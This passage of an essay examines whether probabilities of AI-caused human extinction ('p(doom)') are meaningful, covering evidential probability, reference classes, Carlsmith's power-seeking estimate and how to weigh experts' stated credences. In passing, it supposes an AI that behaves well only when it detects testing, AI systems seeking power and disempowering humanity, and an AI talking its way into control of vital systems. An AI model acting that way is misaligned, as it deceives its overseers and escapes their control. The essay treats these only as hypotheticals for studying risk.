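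### What the evidence supports

If evidential probability (the degree to which evidence supports a claim) exists, then Anna and Ben cannot both be right when they have the same evidence. Timothy Williamson, a leading defender of the idea, points out that the evidence may count strongly against a claim even when everyone is certain that the claim is true. He assumes that each hypothesis has some "intrinsic plausibility" before any investigation, which the evidence then changes according to the usual rules of probability.

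The philosopher Rudolf Carnap made the most determined attempt to calculate how plausible a hypothesis is before investigation. Suppose someone will draw three balls and knows only that each may be white or not. There are eight possible results. If each has a probability of 1/8, then seeing that the first ball is white leaves the probability that the third is white at 1/2, so someone who assigned probabilities this way could never learn from experience.

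Carnap therefore preferred to give 1/4 to each possible number of white balls (none, one, two or three), and to divide each quarter equally among the ways of getting that number. Before any draw, each ball still has a probability of 1/2 of being white. The probability that the first and third are both white is now 1/3, which is 1/4 for all three being white plus 1/12 for only those two being white. So once the first ball is drawn and is white, the probability that the third is white becomes (1/3) ÷ (1/2), or 2/3.

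This answer is precise, and it makes a second white ball more probable once one has been seen. But infinitely many other starting assignments would also allow learning, and they give different answers. Carnap could defend his only as simple and natural, and he later accepted a family of rules that differ in how quickly evidence changes the probabilities. Since this problem arises with just three balls, we seem far from being able to calculate how plausible human extinction is before investigation.

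Williamson replies that a notion can be useful before anyone can define or measure it, but Joyce is among those who doubt that evidential probabilities exist. Even if Williamson is right, we can know roughly where a quantity lies without being able to calculate it. We don't need Carnap's work to see that the rocket team's findings don't support a 95% chance of a landing by 2050, but those findings may not settle whether the figure should be 4% or 7%.

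Philosophers disagree about whether a body of evidence ever permits more than one credence. Permissivists say that it sometimes does, which defenders of the uniqueness thesis deny. Roger White's *Epistemic Permissiveness* (2005) gives the best-known argument for uniqueness. Suppose that a juror's evidence would make it rational either to believe that the defendant is guilty or to believe that he is innocent. White asks why she should bother to weigh the evidence, since she could swallow a pill that produces one of the two beliefs at random and her belief would be just as rational.

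Miriam Schoenfield replies on behalf of the permissivists in *Permission to Believe* (2014). People weigh evidence by different standards, for instance in how much they value simple explanations, and more than one set of standards may be reasonable. A juror will think that her own standards tend to lead her to the truth, so she will think worse of the pill, which may give her the belief that somebody else's standards recommend. This explains why she should not take the pill. But the juror beside her can say the same about his own standards, and anyone who finds it intolerable that neither has a neutral reason to offer the other will side with White.

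Thomas Kelly gives another argument for permissivism in *Evidence Can Be Permissive* (2013). It draws on William James's observation that we want both to believe truths and to avoid errors. Someone who cares more about avoiding errors may reasonably suspend judgement where a bolder person, with the same evidence, reasonably believes. This seems right for plain belief. It is harder to apply to credences, because assigning 20% is neither believing nor suspending judgement, and it isn't obvious whether 20% or 25% is bolder.

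Permissivism may well be true of small differences. If the leader of the rocket team says 5% and her deputy says 6%, it would be strange to insist that one of them must have reasoned badly. But the strong thesis needs much more than this. It needs every value to be permitted, and none of these arguments comes close to showing that. If the evidence leaves the number open between 4% and 7%, somebody who says 90% has still made a mistake. (One might then think it more honest to state the range than a point in it.)

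### Starting apart and coming together

Subjectivists reply to the charge that no rule constrains the number by arguing that evidence will bring people together, even if they may start anywhere. Suppose Clara has a prior of 1% in some claim and David has 90%. Both then receive evidence that they judge ten times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. Clara's odds go from 1:99 to 10:99, a credence of about 9%, and David's go from 9:1 to 90:1, about 99%. Two more independent pieces of evidence of the same strength multiply the odds by another hundred, which raises Clara's credence to about 91% and David's to about 99.99%.

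| Prior | After one piece | After three pieces | After evidence that fits both hypotheses equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 9% | about 91% | 1% |
| 90% | about 99% | about 99.99% | 90% |

After one piece of evidence, the gap between Clara and David grows slightly, from 89 points to just under 90. David's odds stay 891 times Clara's throughout, because each piece of evidence multiplies both by the same number. Their percentages converge only because both approach certainty, where even very different odds correspond to nearly the same percentage.

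Savage proved that, with enough relevant data, people who start with different priors will almost certainly all become highly confident of the truth. Weirich reports a more modest example from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. One person thinks a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads on each toss, and another thinks 20%. They watch twenty tosses, ten of which land heads, and both move towards 50%. How far they move depends on how firmly they held their opinions. If each was as firm as someone who had already seen ten tosses, they end up at 60% and 40%.

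There are exceptions. Someone whose prior is 0 or 1 will never move, because zero odds stay at zero when multiplied. Someone who starts at one in a million will need about six pieces of evidence as strong as Clara's to reach 50%. People must also agree on how strong the evidence is. And as Weirich points out, a strict subjectivist may throw out their old credences and start afresh at any time, in which case nothing is guaranteed.

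The last column of the table is probably the most important for human extinction. Suppose that an AI system behaves perfectly in every test. A safe system would do that, but so might a dangerous one that could tell when it was being tested. Someone who thinks both are equally likely to pass will assign a likelihood ratio of 1, and the result will not change their credence. Someone who thinks a dangerous system would probably make a mistake will take the same result as good news. If most of the available evidence is like this, people who start at 1% and 90% may still hold those credences when the matter is settled, so convergence in principle would not help anyone decide what to do now.

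This does not worry Howson and Urbach, because they regard Bayesian updating as a kind of logic, and logic determines what follows from premises without supplying them. Weirich replies that a man may validly deduce that he is Napoleon and still be mad. The reply is fair, because the critics object to the priors themselves. Weirich adds that even Savage was willing to rule out probabilities that are unreasonable given the evidence, though he did not say which those were.

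### Must every belief have a number?

So far everyone has assumed that Anna's and Ben's opinions have numerical values. Masrani denies this. He is responding to people who argue that we must assign a probability to every empirical claim, or else we will be vulnerable to Dutch books and needlessly inaccurate. He thinks these arguments all depend on a theorem that the physicist Richard Cox published in 1946.

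Cox's theorem has three main assumptions. The first is that the strength of a belief is a real number. The second is that the strength of a belief in not-P depends only on the strength of the belief in P. The third is that the strength of a belief in "P and Q" depends only on how strongly the person believes Q and how strongly they believe P given Q. Anyone who grants all three and some technical conditions must accept that strengths of belief are probabilities, perhaps after a change of scale.

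Masrani calls the first of these the credence assumption, but does not accept it. If every belief has a real number for its strength, then any two beliefs are comparable. You must be more confident that people will land on Mars before 2050, more confident that this year's most popular novel will still be in print in 2100, or exactly as confident of both. But you may well have no view about how they compare, and it is hard to see why that would be irrational. Masrani says that once we drop the assumption, everything ever written about Dutch books and accuracy will "disappear". He adds that a real law of nature would not go away when people stopped believing in it.

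He is right that no law of nature gives beliefs numbers, but the rest of the claim is too strong. Ramsey and de Finetti made their betting arguments some fifteen years before Cox proved his theorem, and they did not use his assumptions. A person can also face a sure loss without having credences. A woman who has none could pay £90 on Monday for a ticket that returns £100 if people land on Mars before 2050, and £90 on Tuesday for a ticket that returns £100 if they don't. She would lose £80 in either case, and rejecting the credence assumption would not prevent the loss.

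But she could have protected herself without adopting a credence. If she never pays more than £20 for either ticket, nobody can sell her a sure loss, and her prices don't imply any single credence in the landing. De Finetti's definition assumes that there is one price at which a person would either buy or sell, and she has no such price. Savage derives numbers from preferences, but one of his axioms is that a person can rank any two options. This is the comparability that Masrani rejects, applied to choices instead of beliefs. Joyce's argument, in its usual form, measures how far a number is from the truth, so it assumes that the person already has numerical credences. Masrani is therefore right that these arguments don't prove that everyone must have an exact credence in everything.

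This doesn't help anyone who has already said "20%", because they have given the belief a number and must therefore be 80% confident that it is false. Masrani also does not think that, without credences, people may believe whatever they like. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he holds that people invent ideas out of thin air and then improve them through criticism, a process he insists is not arbitrary. He illustrates this with the criticism people would get from their family if they announced that they had taken up drinking and driving.

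### "It is 20%, but my evidence does not support 20%"

Suppose the woman by the river says, "There is a 20% chance of a flood tonight, but my evidence does not support 20%." This sounds wrong, though it isn't a contradiction. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed a similar puzzle about belief. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" is absurd, even though both halves could be true.

The sentence is easy to confuse with some harmless ones. She could say that her evidence would equally allow 15% or 25%, and nobody would find it odd for her to admit that the evidence leaves the number open. She could also say that she can't explain where the 20% comes from, as the ferryman might. The original sentence becomes odd when she means that her evidence supports some other figure, say 2%, or gives her no reason to be anywhere near 20%. Her husband would then naturally ask why she said 20%.

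"I like coffee, but my evidence doesn't support liking coffee" is also odd, but only because nobody expects evidence for liking coffee. In the flood sentence, the second half sounds like a reason to take back the first. If the strong thesis were right, the flood sentence should instead be odd in the same way as the coffee sentence, since whether the evidence supports her number would be irrelevant. So people who sincerely state a credence seem to present it as fitting their evidence, which the strong thesis leaves out.

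Someone can still be in the state the sentence describes, like the bettor Schwarz imagined, who is confident of a claim but judges that the evidence makes it improbable. Buchanan and Dogramaci call this mismatch akratic, after the Greek word for acting against one's better judgement. On their theory, the bettor has two separate beliefs, one that the chance is high and another that the chance is low on the bettor's evidence. They say the first leads to action, while the second serves to judge what it is rational to think. The two beliefs ought to match but may not, and someone who reported both would not be lying.

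They also describe cases where someone could rationally say something very like the flood sentence. A meteorologist knows that her data make rain either very likely or very unlikely. She also knows that somebody has given her a drug that stops her reading the data properly, so she settles on 50%. She can truthfully say that the probability of rain is 50% and that her data do not support 50%. But her evidence also includes what she knows about the drug, and all of it together may well support 50%.

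The other case is harder. Williamson imagines someone looking at a clock with no marks on its face. They can see only roughly where the hand points, so they aren't sure exactly what their evidence is. Buchanan and Dogramaci think such a person may rationally be confident of something their evidence supports, while believing that their evidence probably doesn't support it. If this view is right, the flood sentence is sometimes reasonable, though not for someone who knows what their evidence is.

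We can therefore learn something from the oddity about what people commit themselves to when they state a credence, but not whether they have met that commitment. The woman may sincerely believe that her evidence supports 20% and be wrong. Hubinger has presumably never said that his evidence doesn't support more than 10%, so a critic who thinks it doesn't must argue about the evidence itself.

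## Is it guessing all the way down?

A critic who argues about the evidence will soon ask where the number came from. Suppose the woman by the river answers that it flooded on a fifth of the April nights when the water stood this high. Her husband asks why she counted only April nights, and she says that snowmelt makes April different. He asks how she knows that snowmelt matters so much, and she says it just seems that way to her. She has a reason for her 20%, but it depends on her sense of which nights are like this one. Her husband may complain that she has replaced a guess about the flood with a guess about likeness, and that any further reason she gives will also rest on a guess.

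The regress objection is that every estimate rests on another guess. An estimate depends on a choice of past cases, a model or a prior, and whoever makes that choice has to guess what fits the event.

### Which past cases count?

A reference class is the set of past cases that someone groups an event with to estimate its probability. Suppose the town has good records. The river has stood this high on 200 nights and flooded on 10 of them, or 5%. Forty of those nights were in April, and it flooded on 8 of them, or 20%. On five of the April nights the forecast was for heavy rain, as it is tonight, and it flooded on 3 of them, or 60%. All three frequencies are correct, and tonight belongs to all three classes. The five rainy nights are the most similar to tonight, but one flood more or less would change their figure by 20 percentage points. The records don't determine how much similarity to give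 up for a larger sample, so somebody has to decide.

The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem is Your Problem Too* (2007) that this problem isn't limited to people who think probabilities are frequencies. Subjectivists who ask only for coherence avoid it, since they let the woman choose 5%, 20% or 60% as she likes. But Hájek objects that their theory leaves it unclear why her probability should guide anyone's actions. If they add the rule that credences should follow known frequencies, they have to say which frequencies, and the problem returns. He suggests treating every probability as conditional on a description. The chance of a flood can then be 20% given high water in April and 60% given high water in April with rain on the way, without contradiction. He concedes that this doesn't tell anyone which probability to rely on tonight.

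In his essay for the Cosmos Institute, Law applies Hájek's argument to p(doom). Extinction caused by AI might count as a new technology going wrong, a catastrophe for a species, or an unprecedented change in the nature of intelligence. Each description suggests a different probability, and Law sees no principled way to choose among them.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar complaint in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, but they treat it as a matter of degree. An insurer's estimate of someone's risk of a car accident might vary by 20% depending on which drivers it uses for comparison, and that is tolerable. The chance of Greece leaving the euro would have been harder to estimate. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock pointed out that it could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency.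 For extinction caused by AI, people have tried comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these is evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. That is a little too strong, since Alexander's point about harmless technologies is still some reason to start with a low probability, though it doesn't settle whether to start at 5% or at one in a million.

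*Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) separates the problem of predicting one individual probability from the problem of predicting many at once. Statistical tools can greatly reduce the problem for many predictions, though they can't solve it for one. If two models disagree about thousands of drivers, an insurer can take the drivers whom one model rates as riskier than the other does and count how many of them crash, but nobody can do this with human extinction.

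### Theory, judgement and priors

A forecaster without a good reference class might still work from a theory. Narayanan and Kapoor's best example is asteroids. Astronomers can extrapolate the frequency of large impacts from the thousands of small ones they have seen, and data from nuclear tests help show how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. This works because the system is purely physical. Several researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming that it would need about as much as a brain. That assumption is much less certain than the physics of asteroids, and it has no bearing on whether people would lose control of the system.

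Even a large dataset may not help if the model has to extrapolate far beyond it. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal discusses a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over fifty years. The death tolls follow a power law, which appears as a straight line when both axes of the graph are logarithmic. Extending that line to a death toll of everyone on Earth gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism in the next fifty years. But the data cover only about three orders of magnitude, and the extension needs another seven. If the line curved slightly downwards, the chance could be a thousand times lower or more. The estimate therefore depends mostly on a judgement that the line stays straight beyond the data.

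A careful forecaster will therefore allow for the chance that the model is wrong. Suppose a model puts some risk at one in a million. Its user thinks there is a 1% chance that the model is badly mistaken, and that the risk would then be one in a thousand. The total is

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011

or 11 in a million. About ten of those eleven come from the user's two guesses about the model's failure, and only one from the model. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that no model can estimate the probability that it is itself wrong, or what the risk would be if it were. Someone could look up how often similar models have failed, but would then have to judge which models are similar.

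That leaves judgement, the last of the three routes by which, Narayanan and Kapoor say, a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic. They don't think it is really a separate route. A forecaster's judgement needs past cases or a theory to work on as much as an explicit estimate does, and calling the result subjective only excuses the forecaster from explaining it. Their example is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which AI experts and superforecasters (people with top records in forecasting tournaments) spent months trying to persuade one another about such risks. The written rationales contained hardly any quantitative models. Some forecasters imagined an AI talking its way into control of vital systems, or cooling the planet to make computers run faster. Narayanan and Kapoor call this the same speculation that everyone engages in. It is speculation, but it does at least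 give a sceptic something to argue with. (Whether forecasters' past records are a reason to trust them anyway is a separate matter.)

Starting from a prior doesn't help much either because, as Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) point out in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, evidence about extinction is too sparse to make up for a bad one. They discuss the doomsday argument, an attempt to get a prior from almost nothing. Suppose humans have existed for 200,000 years and the present is a random moment in our whole history. Then there is a 2.5% chance that we are in the last fortieth of it, with less than about 5,100 years to go. Another version gives a 20% chance that we won't survive the next century. The versions differ because someone has to choose such things as whether to count years or people.

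Masrani finds a regress in decisions as well. In *Probabilities Without Measurements* he considers choosing a breakfast drink by maximising expected utility. One first has to decide which drinks to consider, which consequences might follow, how probable each consequence is given each drink, and how much each is worth. If one had to make those decisions by maximising expected utility too, each would require further decisions of the same kind, without end. Some other process must supply the numbers, and calling them credences does not identify that process.

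His correspondent Mauricio had argued that people can't help deciding on the basis of their credences, and later suggested that we might be born with a few credences and values, and some ways of updating them. Masrani, in *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, agrees that this would stop the regress. It would explain where people's first credences and values come from, but not whether they are good ones. Evolution may well have given us useful expectations about falling and strangers, but it can hardly have given us any about superintelligent machines.

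Masrani has another argument, which he takes from Karl Popper and which does not depend on a regress. The course of history depends on the growth of knowledge, and nobody can know today what people will discover tomorrow, so nobody can predict the course of history. Masrani thinks this rules out probabilities too. A 10% chance of catastrophe from AI would require someone to spread probabilities over events that nobody can yet describe. (He exempts comets and volcanoes, which presumably don't care what we learn.)

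Popper's argument doesn't work as a disproof. "AI causes human extinction this century" and "it doesn't" cover every possibility, and someone can divide their confidence between them without describing the discoveries that would lead to either. A doctor in 1900 could not have described penicillin, but could reasonably have been confident that medicine would get better at treating infections. The argument does help explain why a p(doom) is so fragile, since a single unforeseen discovery could make it obsolete.

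### Breaking a guess into parts

One way to improve on a single hunch is to divide the question into parts. The best-known attempt for AI is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. He asked how likely it was that, by 2070, AI systems would seek power and cause an existential catastrophe. He gave a credence to each of six steps, assuming the earlier steps had happened, and multiplied the six credences. The table shows his figures and how the result changes if each of the first five is a fifth lower or a fifth higher.

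| Step | A fifth lower | Carlsmith's credence | A fifth higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes feasible to build AI that can plan, understand strategy and outdo people at important tasks | 52% | 65% | 78% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use it | 64% | 80% | 96% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to use | 32% | 40% | 48% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 52% | 65% | 78% |
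| They end up permanently disempowering almost all of humanity | 32% | 40% | 48% |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| All six | about 1.7% | about 5% | about 12.8% |

This is more useful than a bare 5%, because a reader can see where to object. Someone who expects companies to find safe designs easily can dispute the 40% in the third row, while someone who thinks people would switch off a dangerous system in time can accept that figure and dispute the 40% in the fifth row. Two people who both say 5% may also discover that their reasons differ, and that news that should reassure one of them is irrelevant to the other.

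The total is no more reliable than the six credences multiplied to produce it. Few people could say whether their confidence in one of these steps is 40% or 48%, yet shifts of that size move the total from 1.7% to 12.8%. These are extreme cases, since they need every error to go the same way, and errors in different directions would partly cancel. But someone inclined to alarm or to calm will probably lean the same way at each step. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. Raising each of the first five credences by 15% of its value would have doubled his total.

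The steps may also depend on one another more than the forecaster notices. titotal gives the example of Nate Silver, the election forecaster, who in August 2015 put Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination at 2%. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to survive and gave him a 50% chance at each, which comes to 1 in 64. titotal thinks Silver's most likely mistake was to ignore that success at one stage makes success at the next more likely. With an 80% chance at each stage, the answer would have been 26%. Silver later accepted that his estimate had been much too low, though Trump's victory alone doesn't prove this, because unlikely things happen.

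Carlsmith rightly stated his credences conditionally, but he still had to imagine that each earlier step had happened and ask what else would then be true. The opposite danger is treating his product as a complete p(doom), when it is the probability of only one route to catastrophe.

People can even agree on the steps and disagree hugely about the total. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates, one by Lipsitch and Inglesby and the other by Fouchier, of the risk that research on making influenza more dangerous would cause a pandemic. Both used the same simple model, in which someone catches the virus in a laboratory and the safeguards then fail to contain it. Their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million. The shared model at least let readers see which inputs the two sides disagreed about.

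### Does the objection prove too much?

Defenders of p(doom) can reply that all empirical knowledge is in the same position. Every reason needs a further reason, and philosophers since antiquity have seen only three possibilities: the chain of reasons stops at something unsupported, runs in a circle or never ends. *Fading Foundations* (2017) calls this Agrippa's trilemma. *Reducing Causality to Functions with Structural Models* (2023) states it as a theorem about diagrams. Each claim is a dot, and an arrow runs from one dot to another if the first claim helps to justify the second. Any such diagram must contain a dot with no arrow leading to it, a loop, or an endless chain of different dots. The proof assumes nothing about what justification is, so nobody can avoid the result by finding better evidence.

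John Graunt's figures for child deaths are in the same position. To apply his 36 in 100 to children born the next year, he had to assume that the next year would resemble the past. David Hume showed that experience cannot justify this assumption without relying on it. Hans Reichenbach, who believed that probabilities are frequencies, accepted Hume's point. *Reichenbach's Transcendental Probability* (2013) explains that he took a probability to be a limit in an infinite sequence, which no record could verify because all our records are finite. He therefore called probability statements "posits", which we adopt without knowing that they are true because we have to act anyway. If he was right, the probabilities that a life insurer uses are also guesses.

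So the regress objection can't show that a number is worthless just because it rests on unproved judgement, since the same reasoning would rule out life insurance. Narayanan and Kapoor avoid this mistake, because they acknowledge that all three routes require the forecaster and the sceptic to share assumptions that neither can prove. They object that, in the case of AI, none of these routes leads from those assumptions to a reliable number.

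An endless chain of reasons may not even be a problem. One might expect the doubts to pile up until no confidence is left, as when someone takes 99% of 99% of 99% and so on for ever. *Fading Foundations* argues that this is wrong when reasons are a matter of probability. Suppose each claim in a chain has a probability of 0.9 if the next claim down is true, and 0.3 if it is false. If the chain goes on for ever and p is the probability of each claim, then

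p = 0.9p + 0.3(1 − p)

which gives p = 0.75. The probability doesn't shrink to nothing, because each claim has some chance of being true even if the reason for it is false. If the chain stops after ten links, it hardly matters what is at the bottom. Changing the last claim from certainly false to certainly true raises the probability of the top one by only 0.6 of a percentage point.

This surprising result removes one reason for thinking that a belief must have a foundation, but I doubt it helps with p(doom). The answer of 0.75 depends entirely on the 0.9 and the 0.3, and somebody has to supply those. For extinction, the disagreement is precisely about how strongly one claim supports the next.

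The "proves too much" reply therefore works against a critic who says "it's a guess in the end, so ignore it", but it doesn't show that a p(doom) is as good as Graunt's figure. Although both rest on something unproved, Graunt had to assume only that London would go on much as before, and he could have checked the next year's registers to see if he was wrong.

### Guesses that criticism can remove

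Popper's followers insist that all knowledge starts as a guess. Masrani admits that their method has a regress of its own, since people can criticise every criticism. But he cares more that criticism can eliminate a bad guess, so people learn something even though they never reach a foundation.

Masrani illustrates the problem with a passage from *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk by the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord starts from the expert community's view that AI has about a one in two chance of outperforming humans at almost every task within a century. Masrani imagines replying that he is an expert too and puts the chance at 0.00001%. In the same imagined exchange, a heckler claims that the true figure is over three orders of magnitude greater than one half. The heckler's figure can't be a probability, because it would be more than 500, but Masrani's 0.00001% is consistent with the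 rules of probability. Masrani says we learn nothing from such an exchange, because anyone can defend any number by saying that an expert believes it.

That is a fair objection to a number given without supporting arguments. But Mauricio pointed out in his opening letter that Ord spends most of the book arguing for the credences he states near the end. Critics can challenge those arguments, and they can challenge Carlsmith's estimate too. If somebody found an easy and reliable way to make powerful AI safe, his third step would fail and his 5% estimate would fall.

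Masrani quotes the physicist David Deutsch, who adds that a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that one can't change its details without losing its ability to explain what it did before. Law uses the same idea against p(doom), arguing that someone can replace a story about deceptive AI with one about competition for resources, and move from 5% to 7.5%, without anything going wrong. Law seems right about the exact figure. Criticism may destroy a reason for thinking that the risk is high, but it will rarely show that a step in the argument deserves 40% and not 48%. So by Popper's standard, a p(doom) supported by argument can belong in the discussion, but stating it to two digits is usually unjustified.

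### What would change the number?

Guesses also differ in what would make someone give them up. titotal asks readers to guess the population of Tanzania, and a wrong guess will last only until someone looks up the figure. He also imagines a man called Ed who knows nothing about supervolcanoes. Ed wants to be humble, so he gives a 5% chance that the one at Yellowstone will erupt catastrophically in the next fifty years. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, and Ed can correct himself as soon as he hears it.

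Some stated probabilities change with the wording of the question, even when the evidence stays the same. titotal quotes a survey in which 912 college graduates gave a median probability of 2% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, people from the same sample saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. The examples may have pulled the answers down, or the percentages may have pushed them up, since people rarely use percentages for very small chances. Experts may be steadier than these members of the public, but the result is a good reason to ask anyone with a p(doom) what would change it.

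Law argues that p(doom) responds to nothing outside the speaker's head. His test of a useful probability is "whether the world can correct it". Graunt's figure passes because it could be checked against the parish registers. If an epidemiologist in early 2020 had said that COVID killed 10% of the people it infected, rather than 1%, hospital data would soon have shown the mistake. But if somebody's p(doom) is 30%, no outcome could show that the number was wrong, because 30% is consistent both with AI going well and with everyone dying. Law therefore calls p(doom) "not even wrong", an insult he borrows from the physicist Wolfgang Pauli.

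Taken strictly, this requirement is too strong. No outcome could refute the woman's 20% probability of a flood tonight either, or a 40% chance of drawing a white ball on a single draw. The urn and the river allow many trials, and Law accepts that a forecaster's habit of saying 17% can be tested over hundreds of events. But evidence can also correct a single credence before the event happens. When her husband reads the gauge upstream, the woman should change her 20% at once.

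A p(doom) can be open to correction in this way if the person who holds it says what would change it. Suppose someone at 30% says that a reliable method of detecting when an AI is deceiving its testers is half as likely to appear by 2030 if we are heading for extinction as if we aren't. If the method appears, their odds should go from 3:7 to 3:14, or about 18%. They have committed to revising their estimate based on something we can check within a few years. Law's insult fits someone who would stay at 30% whatever researchers found, because they have made no such commitment.

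But Law has a good answer. Even if researchers find out whether the method works, they can't find out whether "half as likely" was right. For COVID, hospital data went into models that people could test against actual deaths, but nobody has a tested model linking laboratory findings about AI to extinction. Evidence can therefore correct many of the factual claims that go into a p(doom), but getting from those claims to the number still takes judgement, which people can argue about but can't check by measurement.

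This may be part of why people with very different probabilities find it so hard to persuade one another. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the report on the 2022 tournament, which found that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, although they could earn money by persuading others. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that went well beyond AI.

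## When does someone's stated probability give a listener a reason to believe?

Participants in the 2022 tournament could at least read one another's arguments, but a newspaper reader who sees only a p(doom) has to decide whether the number alone is a reason to change their mind.

The person who holds a credence can't use it as a reason to believe. Suppose the woman by the river has looked at the water, thought about the snowmelt and arrived at 20%. She based that 20% on her evidence, so she can't add it to the evidence. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, point out that people who did this would change their credence just by combining it with itself. Someone who is 80% confident of a claim has odds of 4 to 1. If they counted their own confidence as new evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4, their odds would rise to 16 to 1, or about 94%.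 Doing the same with their new confidence would raise the odds to 256 to 1, even though they had learned nothing new about the claim.

Her neighbour can use her 20%, though. Roger White, in *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers* (2009), compares other people's beliefs to the readings of an instrument. A thermometer has no reasons for its reading, and people rely on it because the reading rises with the temperature. Likewise, the neighbour doesn't have to know why the woman is 20% confident, as long as her confidence tends to be higher on nights when the river floods.

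White also asks whether people should treat themselves as thermometers. Sometimes they can. The ferryman who says "one in five" without knowing why may have noticed that his hunches about the river are usually good. His hunch is then evidence for him too, but he can use it only once, to arrive at his 20%. People can also learn that they are unreliable. Christensen (2016), in *Disagreement, Drugs, etc*, mentions lack of sleep, lack of oxygen and alcohol. Someone who has been awake for two days has a reason to doubt their own confident judgement, as they would doubt a thermometer they had dropped.

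### How far a number should move the listener

Suppose a forecaster has given probabilities for 1,000 possible events, 500 of which happened. She said "80%" for 200 of the 1,000, and 160 of those happened, so she is well calibrated at 80%. She said "80%" for 32% of the events that happened (160 of 500) and 8% of those that didn't (40 of 500). She is therefore four times as likely to say "80%" when an event will happen as when it won't, a likelihood ratio of 4. A listener who starts with even odds should move to 4 to 1, a credence of 80%.

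Now suppose another man answers "80%" to every question. He says it whether or not the event will happen, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the listener should ignore him.

This man isn't necessarily badly calibrated. It is sunny in Southern California on about 80% of days, in an example that Easwaran and colleagues use, so someone there who forecast an 80% chance of sun every morning would be right about 80% of the time. But anyone who knows the climate would learn nothing from him. A listener should respond to how far a forecast departs from what the speaker would have said without any particular evidence, which Easwaran and colleagues call the break-even point. If q is the stated probability and b is the break-even point, then

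likelihood ratio = [q / (1 − q)] ÷ [b / (1 − b)]

For the first forecaster, b was 50%, because half the events in her questions happened. For sunshine in Southern California, b is 80%, so a forecast of 80% has a ratio of 1. The break-even point can also account for a forecaster's temperament. Easwaran and colleagues imagine a Los Angeles Clippers fan who is always too hopeful about the next game. His friend might treat a forecast of 60% from him as uninformative.

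Two people who both put p(doom) at 10% can give a listener reason to move in opposite directions. Suppose one started at 50% and was reassured by what she learned about AI, so the likelihood ratio of her evidence is 1/9. The other started at 1% and was alarmed by what he learned, so his ratio is 11. If a listener also starts at 1% and all of this evidence would be new to her, her probability should fall to about 0.1% after hearing from the first speaker but rise to 10% after hearing from the second. Newspapers print the 10% but hardly ever the starting point, and many speakers probably couldn't say what theirs was.

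Sometimes the listener doesn't need to know the starting point. Suppose the woman and her husband agree on 20%, and he then goes out to read the gauge. If he comes back and says 5%, she should adopt his figure, because he knows everything she knows and more. Price had this kind of case in mind when he described a partial assertion as passing a credence from speaker to listener. A newspaper reader may be in nearly the same position towards an AI researcher, but only if the researcher also weighs evidence in a way the reader would accept.

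Some people's confidence is a reason to doubt what they say. Easwaran and colleagues call them anti-experts, and suggest that most of us know a film critic or political pundit like this.

### When several people agree

Three independent reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, multiply the odds by 64. A listener who starts with even odds ends up about 98.5% confident, although none of the three speakers was more than 80% sure. If two of the speakers were only repeating the third, the listener should be just 80% confident, because the repetitions add no evidence.

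It is often right to become more confident than anyone who has stated a probability. Easwaran and colleagues borrow an example from David Christensen, in which a doctor is 97% confident that she has worked out the right dose of a drug. A colleague does the calculation separately and is 96% confident of the same dose. Averaging the two would make the first doctor slightly less sure than before, though her colleague has just confirmed her answer. Multiplying the odds (about 32 to 1 and 24 to 1) gives over 99.8%, which is much more sensible, because two separate calculations are very unlikely to arrive at the same wrong dose.

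*Updating on the evidence of others*, by Pettigrew and Weisberg, gives a further justification for the same multiplication. For opinions about an objective chance, multiplying has the same effect as adding the other person's evidence to one's own, even if the two people never discuss that evidence.

All this depends on the reports being independent, meaning that once we know whether the event will happen, one person's report gives no further clue to what the others will say. Easwaran and colleagues show how easily reports can stop being independent. Three friends have credences of 80%, 60% and 60% in some claim. If the first friend learns what the other two think, she should raise her credence to 90%. But suppose those two talk to each other first, and each moves to 69%. If the first friend then treats the two 69%s as independent, she moves to 95%. She has counted both opinions twice, since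 each of the other two has already taken the other's into account.

People who publish a p(doom) have often read one another's work and seen one another's numbers. Suppose ten experts all say 10%, and a listener treats their reports as independent. If she starts at 50% and uses that as her break-even point, the stated probability that would leave her credence unchanged, her credence in extinction falls to about 1 in 3.5 billion. If she starts at 1% and uses that as the break-even point, the same ten reports leave her almost certain of extinction. Both results are absurd because she treats ten people who have studied much the same arguments as if each had independent evidence.

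A case with two weather forecasters is probably a better model. They study the same data, and each thinks that the data support either a 60% or a 40% chance of rain. Each is 75% sure that 60% is the correct reading, which gives a credence in rain of 55%. When they find that they agree, they should become 90% sure, and their credence in rain rises to 58%. Agreement from more forecasters could push it towards 60%, but never beyond. If experts on AI are like this, their agreement is a reason to think that they have read the arguments correctly, but it doesn't make the arguments any stronger.

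### The invented expert and the climatologists

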